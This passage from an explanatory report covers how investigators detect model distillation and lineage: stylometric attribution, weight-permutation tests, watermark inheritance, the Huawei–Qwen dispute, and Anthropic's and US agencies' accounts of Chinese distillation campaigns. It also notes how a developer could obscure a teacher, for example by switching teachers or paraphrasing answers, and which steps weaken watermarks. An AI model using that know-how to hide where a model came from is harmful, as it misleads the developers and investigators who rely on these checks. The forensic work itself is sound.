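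The patterns seem to last unless a new teacher replaces the old one. Jang and colleagues followed 13 publicly documented model series, with five different teachers, through later training such as reinforcement learning. Compared with the other candidate teachers, every later version was still closer to its own teacher than the model had been before distillation.

### Which commercial models others resemble

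In *Who's Behind the Text?* (October 2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues introduced another method, ATLAS, which identifies the family of models that wrote a text, such as GPT or Claude. They adapted a Qwen model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, so that each version predicts one family's writing well. To test a suspected student, they check which version assigns the highest probability to its text, after correcting for the probability each version assigns to text from unrelated models. ATLAS needs only the text of the student's final answers, not its reasoning.

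ATLAS correctly identified the teacher's family for all six public student models with a stated teacher. It attributed between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the right family. Two of the students trained on GPT were built on different base models, one from Alibaba and one from Meta. ATLAS attributed both to GPT, so it was not just recognising the base model.

Ko and colleagues then tested models with no confirmed teacher. For some of these models, the table shows the percentage of texts that ATLAS attributed to each family.

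| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Grok-4.7 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

These results only partly match Anthropic's accusations. Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo, from two of the accused companies, resemble Claude, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the third, resembles GPT. GLM-5.2 also resembles Claude, although Anthropic's statement does not name its developer. The mismatches do not refute the accusations, since training on Claude's answers on coding and tool use might leave little trace in the ordinary prose that ATLAS examines. Ko and colleagues report only resemblance and do not assume that any of these models learned from another.

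ATLAS compares a model with only three families, so a model that learned from something else will still resemble one of them most. As a partial safeguard, ATLAS counts the texts that none of the three adapted versions predicts better than the original Qwen model. The proportion of such texts was 68% and 75% for two comparison models with no reported distillation from these families, and 0.4% or less for the DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi models. Two comparison models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. They also come from older model families, so recent models might score differently just because their training data contains more AI-written text from the web.

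ATLAS may also be biased towards Claude when classifying text from newer models. In a separate test with five model families, it labelled 33% of Gemini texts and 14% of GPT texts as Claude's when they came from newer versions than those it was trained on. When the subject matter also changed, the figures rose to 53% and 24%. The same kind of error could account for some of the resemblance between recent Chinese models and Claude, but it cannot explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.7 were classified as GPT.

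### Several teachers, rewritten answers and related models

Most of these experiments used one teacher, but commercial developers may use several. If a model learns from them one after another, their order affects which one the tests identify. Jang and colleagues trained students of one teacher on 800 answers from a second. After 80 of these answers, SCOUT identified the second teacher in 29 of 36 cases, and after 200 it did so in all 36. In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, they then removed the second teacher from the list of candidates, and SCOUT identified the first in only 6 of 18 cases, no better than guessing. The reference-based test also switched to the second teacher for 14 of the 18 students.

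A developer could exploit this to hide a teacher, though the student might perform worse as a result. Students that switched to a weaker second teacher lost 10 to 14 percentage points on two mathematics tests, while those that switched to a stronger one gained about 14.

No method that looks only at a model's present text can fully solve this problem. Jang and colleagues prove a limit for an investigator who must choose between two equally likely training histories:

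highest possible accuracy = (1 + d) / 2

Here d measures how much the text produced by the two resulting models differs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If d is 0.2, even the best possible test is right only 60% of the time, and if d is 0, it is no better than guessing. Failing to find a teacher's traces is therefore poor evidence that the developer never used that teacher.

Teachers whose answers are mixed together may be easier to find than teachers used in sequence. Dream-7B, a model that fills in a text gradually instead of writing from left to right, was trained on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SCOUT's measurements showed it moving closer to both. But SCOUT normally identifies only one teacher, and these measurements required knowing in advance which two to look for.

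A developer can have one model generate the answers and another paraphrase them before training. Rawat and colleagues do not know whether their test would then identify the first model, the second or neither as the teacher. Tang and Yen's paraphrasing experiments suggest that both models can affect the student, so a test might identify the paraphrasing model even though the trait under investigation came from the original teacher.

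Finally, the candidates may be related to one another. Jang and colleagues tested R1's six official students and s1.1-32B, each time adding the other six models to the list of candidates. SCOUT had named R1 for all seven without these additions, but named it for only one with them. The reference-based test still named R1 for six of the seven, but only because the researchers had the right base models. Without those, an investigator could at best conclude that a model had learned from R1, either directly or through another model that R1 had taught.

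## Weight comparisons, watermarks and public disputes over a model's origin

Tests that rely only on a model's ordinary writing have high or uncertain error rates. Investigators can sometimes get firmer evidence. If they have the weights of two models, they can test whether one descends from the other. A teacher's developer can also mark the teacher's text in advance so that the mark shows up in students trained on it. The best of these tests have a known false-alarm rate, but the measurement behind a prominent public accusation against Huawei in 2025 did not.

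### Comparing two sets of weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use an arbitrary feature of neural networks. Each layer contains many hidden units, and their order does not matter. If two units swap places along with their connections, the model computes exactly the same outputs. The position of each unit is an accident of the random weights from which training started. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them where they are, so a descendant has similar units to its ancestor in the same positions. The test checks for this:

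1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the positions of the paired units agree:

r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [h(h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. If a layer has five units and the pairing matches the first three with their counterparts but swaps the last two, then Σ d² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give an r of at least 0.9, so the probability of an r this high if the models are unrelated (the p-value) is about 4%. With 10,000 units, even an r of 0.1 would be about ten times the typical chance value.

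Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant of Llama 2, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B. Training two models on the same data does not by itself cause false alarms, because the test's p-value is valid whatever the training data.

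Reordering the units after fine-tuning would defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one that realigns the units first. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The second test does not give an exact p-value, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

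Neither test can rule out distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. A student trained on a teacher's text adjusts its own weights and never receives the teacher's. If a company were accused of distilling Claude, the tests could therefore find no match between the models whether or not the accusation was true.

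A match can still be useful for studying inheritance, because it shows that the teacher and student share a base model, which makes subliminal learning more likely.

### Agreement on the next token

Many suspected models are available only through an online service, so nobody outside the company can compare their weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for weight descent by comparing the models' answers. They give the suspect and a candidate parent the same random prompts, chosen to avoid obvious continuations, and count how often both models produce the same next token:

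agreement = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the researchers measure the suspect's agreement with control models that are not its ancestors. They count the candidate as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more than every control does.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 350. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.0006. Making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter thresholds for some of them. The p-value is below even the strictest threshold, 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, so the candidate passes.

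The method was tested on more than 600 public models. Precision is the proportion of parents named by the method that were correct, and recall is the proportion of derived models whose parent the method found.

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
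| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Precision fell with more prompts, although more prompts usually make a statistical test more reliable. The 5% error limit applies only to the claim that the suspect agrees with the candidate more than with the controls. With enough prompts, the test also detects small but real similarities that have other causes, such as similar training data. Distillation might be another cause, since it brings a student's choice of tokens closer to its teacher's. A positive result may therefore not show whether a model started from the candidate's weights or was trained to imitate its text.

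The choice of controls matters even more than the number of prompts. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. Some of the smaller models specialised in subjects such as medicine and code. If none of the controls shares a suspect model's speciality, any other model with that speciality will look like its parent.

### The order of the training data

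Agreement between models is also an unreliable sign of descent because independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual descendant, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Their own test uses the order of the original model's training examples, an order that unrelated models should not share.

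Language models remember recent examples slightly better than older ones. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order is random and an unrelated model has no reason to reflect it. The original developer measures how probable the suspect finds each training example and, as in the reference-based test, subtracts the figure for a reference model, in this case an unrelated one:

score of an example = log P(example | suspect) − log P(example | reference model)

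The developer then calculates the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the training examples. A positive correlation means that the suspect model shows stronger memorization of later examples, as a descendant would.

The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n for n examples. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore typical of chance with 10,000 examples, but ten times the typical chance value with a million.

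Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned by various developers from the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The weakest results came from three small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. One version was listed as trained on data with duplicates removed, but its scores followed the order of the original dataset instead, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

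The method works even when the suspect model's service returns only text, because the developer can estimate probabilities from its answers. The test is harder if the developer cannot query the model and has only text that someone else generated with it. In that case, one version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens, even for text from an unmodified model. Another needed only a few hundred, but required retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data.

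A student distilled from the original model's text might also carry a trace of that model's training order, since models sometimes repeat phrases they have memorised. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test this, and the trace in generated text is so weak that probably little of it would reach a student.

Normally only the original developer knows the order of the training examples, and many developers do not want to disclose their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would still need proof that the record predates the dispute, because an accuser could otherwise arrange the examples to fit the probabilities the suspect model assigns to them.

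### How a watermark gets into a student

A text watermark replaces the random numbers that a model uses to choose its words with numbers calculated from a secret key. In the scheme known as Gumbel-max, the key and the last few tokens give every possible next token v a number R(v) between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

R(v)^(1 / p(v))

where p(v) is the model's probability for that token. Suppose a sentence about the weather could continue with "grey", at a probability of 0.6, or "overcast", at 0.4. If the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8, their values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Averaged over all possible keys, it still writes "grey" 60% of the time.

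Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and score each token as −ln(1 − R). The average score is 1 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text. "Overcast" scores −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.6.

The watermark key always produces the same numbers after the same few tokens, so the teacher keeps favouring the same words in the same contexts. A student trained on enough of this text learns those preferences. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, were the first to show that tests could reliably detect this effect, which they call radioactivity. They fine-tuned a Llama model on question-and-answer pairs from a watermarked Llama 2 teacher. With access to the student's weights, they detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text carried it.

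In more recent experiments with reasoning models, Sander, Chang and colleagues (*TextSeal*, 2026) distilled one of R1's students into a smaller Qwen model. They used text with three different watermarks, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. All three passed to the students, and the strongest result had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. The setting favoured detection because the researchers had the students' weights and the exact text they had trained on. Watermarking did not impair the distillation, as students trained on marked text gained 11 to 15 percentage points on a mathematics test, compared with 11 for a student trained on unmarked text.

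A teacher model can leave a mark on a student even if it writes no text for it. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still acquired a detectable pattern in how it presented answers and solved problems.

### Detecting a watermark from text alone

A teacher's developer usually has neither the student's weights nor its training data. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, published a test in October 2026 that needs only the suspect's answers:

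1. Choose a subject, such as mathematics, and have the teacher answer 512 questions under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used in service.
2. Collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 other questions.
3. For each set of answers, calculate how the weights of a small separate model would have to change to make those answers more probable. This gives one direction of change for each key and one for the suspect.
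4. Remove the components common to ordinary models' answers, which mostly reflect the subject and format.
5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

The p-value depends only on the rank of the real key:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect model never learned from watermarked text, the real key is one random key among 1,000, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This holds without any assumptions about how unrelated models write. The decoys serve the same purpose as the control teachers in the experiments on inheritance, since they come from the same teacher and differ only in the key.

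Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students for each of three versions of the watermark, using 24 starting models. The versions differ in how many preceding tokens determine the keyed numbers. The table shows the percentage of students detected at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The older test is the text-only version from Sander and colleagues' 2024 work.

| Preceding tokens used | New test | Older test |
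|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The older test relies on particular sequences of tokens recurring, which happens less often as the sequences get longer. The new test mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics. One exception was a Qwen3 base model that reached 87% on a mathematics test after distillation, yet with three preceding tokens the new test detected only 24% of its students.

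Even with a detection rate of 45%, a positive result is far stronger evidence than a match in writing style. Dividing that rate by the false positive rate of 0.1% gives a likelihood ratio of 450, compared with about 2.6 for the reference-based test. If an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the suspect learned from the teacher, a positive result would raise it to about 99%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 12%.

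The test works best when its questions cover the subject on which the student was distilled. In one experiment with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 83% of students when the questions came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training data. It detected 38% and 10% with two other mathematics collections, 4% with programming questions and 1% with general conversation, which is no better than chance. Detection also depends on the proportion of watermarked text. The test did no better than chance when that proportion was 10% or less, and detected over 90% of students when it was 75% or more.

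Processing the training data in some ways can also weaken a watermark. Training the student further can hide the watermark from the text-only test, but Chang and colleagues still detected it in most such students when they had the weights and the original training text.

The guarantee applies only if the key was drawn at random and the developer fixed it before examining the suspect model. A developer who tests many models should also expect some false alarms, and several could occur together if the key happens to resemble patterns common in ordinary models.

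### Watermarks in commercial models

Watermarks are now being added to models at the centre of the distillation disputes. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID. The company says it is doing this to comply with the EU AI Act and does not mention distillation. It also plans to add the watermark to older models. A student model trained on Claude's text before the watermark was added cannot have inherited it.

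The watermark will probably be weakest in code, which Anthropic says is among the material its competitors wanted most. It works only where several words would do equally well, and code often has to be exact. The watermark also contains no information about users, so detecting it in a student model would not show which account had collected the text.

A watermark can be detected in a company's model even if the company never queried Claude to train it, because the company may have unknowingly collected watermarked text from the web. The text-only test would probably miss a small amount of such text, but the 2024 experiment suggests that a test with access to the weights could detect it. Anthropic notes that several other major providers are introducing their own watermarks, so this ambiguity will affect them too.

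### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE as an open model, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, not of distilling that model. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides part of its work among several sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can make such a model by copying an ordinary model's layers into the sub-networks and training further, which is called upcycling.

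Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the weights vary in each of four attention matrices, which determine how a model relates the words in a text to one another. This gave one value per layer for each matrix, and they calculated the correlation between the two models' values across layers. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

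The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's published code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July, denying that it had trained Pangu from another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab called Pangu the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab also said it had properly licensed and labelled all open-source components. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and the dispute seems to have ended without an independent verdict.

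A correlation of 0.927 sounds decisive, but unrelated models can easily produce one. Suppose the weights of two independently trained models vary as follows.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The correlation is 0.96, higher than the figure for Pangu and Qwen, although the models share only a tendency for variation to grow with depth. Similar architectures and training methods could produce this trend in many models, but a shared architecture would not put thousands of hidden units in the same order.

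Yoon and colleagues' own figures suggest the same problem. Correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9, although many of those models differ in size and probably started from different weights. The group checked the method on known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba upcycled from an earlier Qwen, and found very similar curves, but this doesn't show that unrelated models score low.

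A later paper, *Who Built This Model?* (2026), casts more doubt on the method. It compares several ways of measuring similarity between weights, including one labelled PDF, which is probably the method used against Huawei. All gave scores close to 1 for models with a known common origin. For models of independent origin, two of the other methods gave scores near zero, but PDF still gave high ones. A high PDF score is therefore weak evidence of descent, though this does not show that Huawei's denial is true.

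In the dispute, people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days before anyone showed it alongside the scores of unrelated pairs. The tool described in *modelDNA* (2026), which traces models through their weights, therefore reports the scores of unrelated pairs with every result, and describes the weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model. *STEMMA* likewise warns against using its scores as the sole basis for attributing a model or taking action against its developer.

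Zhu and colleagues' second test would have suited this case better, because it works across architectures and the weights of both models were public. But even a clear negative result would have shown only that the other model's weights were not derived from Qwen's. That model could still have been trained on text generated by Qwen.

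## Records kept by developers and service providers

Investigators use weight comparisons, watermarks and statistical tests to infer a finished model's origins. Records made during training can show more directly which teacher a developer used. Some developers, mainly those who release open models, publish these records. In disputed cases, the best records are usually the query logs of the teacher's provider, which outsiders cannot inspect.

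### What developers disclose

A developer may describe a model's training data partly in a technical report, partly on the datasets' web pages and partly in code. Other models often helped to make those datasets, and those models have training histories of their own. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, first tried to trace these histories by hand, but many hours of work did not produce a reasonably complete list for even one model. They then built a system called ModSleuth, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and works in four steps:

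1. Collect a model's official reports, dataset pages and code.
2. List every model and dataset they mention, and work out which version each name refers to.
3. Record each dependency together with the passage that supports it.
4. Repeat the process for the models and datasets found.

Another Claude model then checked the evidence, and the counts below include only dependencies it confirmed. The two models may share some mistakes because both come from Anthropic.

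The researchers applied ModSleuth to four well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nemotron 3 Super from NVIDIA, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. ModSleuth found 1,060 confirmed dependencies, more than three times as many as the best general-purpose AI system found when given the same task in a single prompt. The four models themselves had 484 of these dependencies, and models and datasets further upstream had the other 576. Some chains of dependencies were eight steps long.

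A wider count of 1,654 adds dependencies that ModSleuth found while tracing upstream models and datasets separately.

| How the earlier model or dataset contributed | Confirmed dependencies |
|---|---|
| Served as training data | 813 |
| Generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data | 350 |
| Supplied weights | 28 |
| Helped to test the model or compare designs | 360 |
| Supplied a method | 103 |

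Adhikesaven and colleagues call the 463 dependencies in the last two rows indirect, because they influenced development without being part of the training. Comparing weights could reveal at most the 28 dependencies in the third row.

Nobody knows how many dependencies developers leave out. ModSleuth finds only disclosed dependencies, so its counts are a minimum. Even these can be hard to find, and some surprised the models' own developers. For example, DR Tulu's main paper says that OpenAI models generated its training data, but an appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA. The tool's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, so DR Tulu probably learned from Claude as well. An investigator who relied on the main paper would have missed Claude as a candidate teacher.

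### Finding every model that shares a flaw

If DeepSeek-R1 turned out to have a systematic error, an investigator could use these records to list the models and datasets that R1 helped to make. R1 appears 43 times in the graph as a generator, filter or judge of data, second only to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which appears 70 times. An error could also reach other models through R1's students. For example, NVIDIA trained versions of Nemotron 3 on a set of mathematics problems and solutions written partly by R1's 32-billion-parameter student.

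Such a list shows which models to test, but not which ones have the flaw. Training on R1's mathematics solutions, for instance, is unlikely to pass on its political refusals, so the investigator also needs to know what the prompts were about. A model missing from the list may still have the flaw. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model with few recorded dependencies may just have a developer that discloses less.

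A model can also influence another without writing any of its training text. Hugging Face selected some of SmolLM3's mathematical web pages with a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings. Ai2 used Qwen3-32B to judge some of Olmo 3's answers during reinforcement learning, when no correct answer was available to compare them with. If Qwen's judgments favoured a certain slant, training would reward it, but a search of the training text for Qwen's answers would find nothing.

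Licences affect which flaws a model could inherit. When Ai2 used a set of NVIDIA reasoning examples for Olmo 3, it kept those from DeepSeek and Qwen models and dropped any that involved Llama. It also rebuilt three datasets with Qwen models instead of Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider this careful practice because Qwen's licence is more permissive. However, it also made Olmo 3 more dependent on Chinese teacher models.

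### From a query to an inherited behaviour

If a developer does not disclose its teacher, the teacher's provider may still have logs. To show from the logs that a student inherited a behaviour, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The student's developer, or someone supplying it, sent queries to the teacher.
2. The developer stored the answers.
3. The developer trained the student on them.
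4. That training changed the behaviour in question.

A company's engineers might use Claude for everyday programming without keeping its answers, or store the answers only to compare them with their own model's. Even training on the answers may leave a particular behaviour unchanged. For example, R1's student models learned its reasoning but almost none of its censorship.

The overall probability is the product of the four, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Suppose an investigator is 99% sure of the queries, 95% sure of the storage and 85% sure of the training, but gives only a 20% chance that the training caused a particular refusal:

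0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16

Even if better logs removed all doubt about the queries, the result could still be 16%. The investigator would learn far more from an experiment that tests whether such training produces the refusal.

### What Anthropic's logs show

In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's total would be enough to influence a student model, since Tang and Yen's student models acquired an attitude to risk from fewer than 17,000 answers.

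To identify who sent the queries, Anthropic compared IP addresses, payment methods, timing and other data attached to the requests. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The prompts appear to have been written to collect training data. Anthropic says that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of a single prompt tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is valuable as training data but has few other uses.

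Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns that it attributes with high confidence to seven Chinese companies. It gives exchange counts for five of the seven.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Saved them and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
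| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Saved at least some and extracted Claude's reasoning for training |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Extracted Claude's reasoning for training |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Recorded and cleaned Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Generated training data from its own users' conversations |

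According to Anthropic, one of the other two companies, MiniMax, used a shell company to set up a service that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models, probably to collect customers' exchanges with the models. The other, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

The total for Alibaba is much higher than the 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June that Anthropic reported to US lawmakers in June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The two figures are compatible if traffic averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 million exchanges a day after 5 June until the end of July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have linked some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba only later.

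Some of the logs also show that companies stored Claude's answers, because the companies later sent saved material back to Claude. Claude gives outside users a coded reference to its full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and submitted them in new sessions to make Claude write the reasoning out. Zhipu sent reasoning it had already captured back to Claude for cleaning, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days.

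The evidence that companies trained on the answers is uneven. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation code and launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could presumably follow some of the training in its own logs. Anthropic makes a more specific claim about the three Qwen versions but does not explain how it knows which versions the transcripts helped to train.

Nobody can tell from the logs which behaviours changed. Anthropic says that distillation produced large gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. In February it said that distilled models were unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards, and it now says that the safeguards "do not transfer". It has published no figures on the gains or the safeguards. Because Anthropic has the actual prompts, it could run a controlled comparison that outsiders cannot. This would show how such data can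 affect a student model, but not how it affected Qwen.

### Shared accounts and resold answers

Even the counts of queries from each company are less certain than they appear. Companies in China usually reach Claude through proxy services, which Uren describes as a large grey market that also serves students, programmers and hobbyists. The proxies charge as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because they also sell records of customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all of an account's traffic to one company could therefore overstate that company's share.

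A company that trains a model on purchased Claude transcripts may never query Claude itself. Anthropic's logs would contain the answers in those transcripts, but under the accounts of unrelated users.

Some companies also passed off Claude's answers as their own models'. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed the answers as if they came from Kimi. DeepSeek did the same for selected customers who used outside coding tools.

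This can mislead audits. A researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have received Claude's answers and found a strong resemblance to Claude, even if Kimi had learned nothing from Claude's outputs. Researchers can avoid this by running a model's published weights themselves.

The forwarded requests may also have covered more subjects than prompts written for distillation. They included work on a Chinese police case-management system and on data from a Russian government agency. If Moonshot and DeepSeek trained on the answers, their models could have learned more about how Claude handles sensitive requests, including when it refuses.

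### Corroboration and replies

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the disclosures to argue for export controls on advanced chips. OpenAI has reported similar activity. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" distillation, a more cautious claim than Anthropic's about Qwen's training. Just Security reports that OpenAI also told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

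The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. Those answers could explain why the models resemble each other, but not the accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek's researchers.

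### The US government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint warning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop models.

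The agencies state the distillation as fact, but say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Their advisory also names the models that the data helped to train, which query logs could not show. For instance, the agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. This overlap is weaker corroboration if the agencies relied on Anthropic's logs. But they probably had other sources too, because they list gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, among Moonshot's teachers. Anyone can download that model and run it privately without leaving a trace in OpenAI's logs, but Moonshot could also have used it through a hosting service that kept records.

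The claim about Fable is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. Moonshot might have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller, or the agencies might have evidence that Anthropic lacked or did not publish.

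### Release dates that do not fit

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 came out later. For each model with a clear release date, the table shows the next version of V3 or R1 released after it.

| Model listed as a teacher | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
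|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

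The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. They may refer to smaller versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

The agencies may be using "R1 and V3" to include later versions. That would resolve most of the conflict, although six days is too short to collect answers, train on them and release a model. It would not explain the dates of the campaign, since Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. The agencies also list Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher of MiniMax's M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November.

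These errors suggest that the agencies combined evidence of which models a company queried with a less precise idea of which models it was training. The errors do not show that the campaigns never happened. For the original R1 and the students DeepSeek distilled from it, the list leaves only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller GPT model as possible teachers. It omits o1, which ranked among the most likely teachers of R1 in Rawat and colleagues' test.

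### Altered answers as a defence

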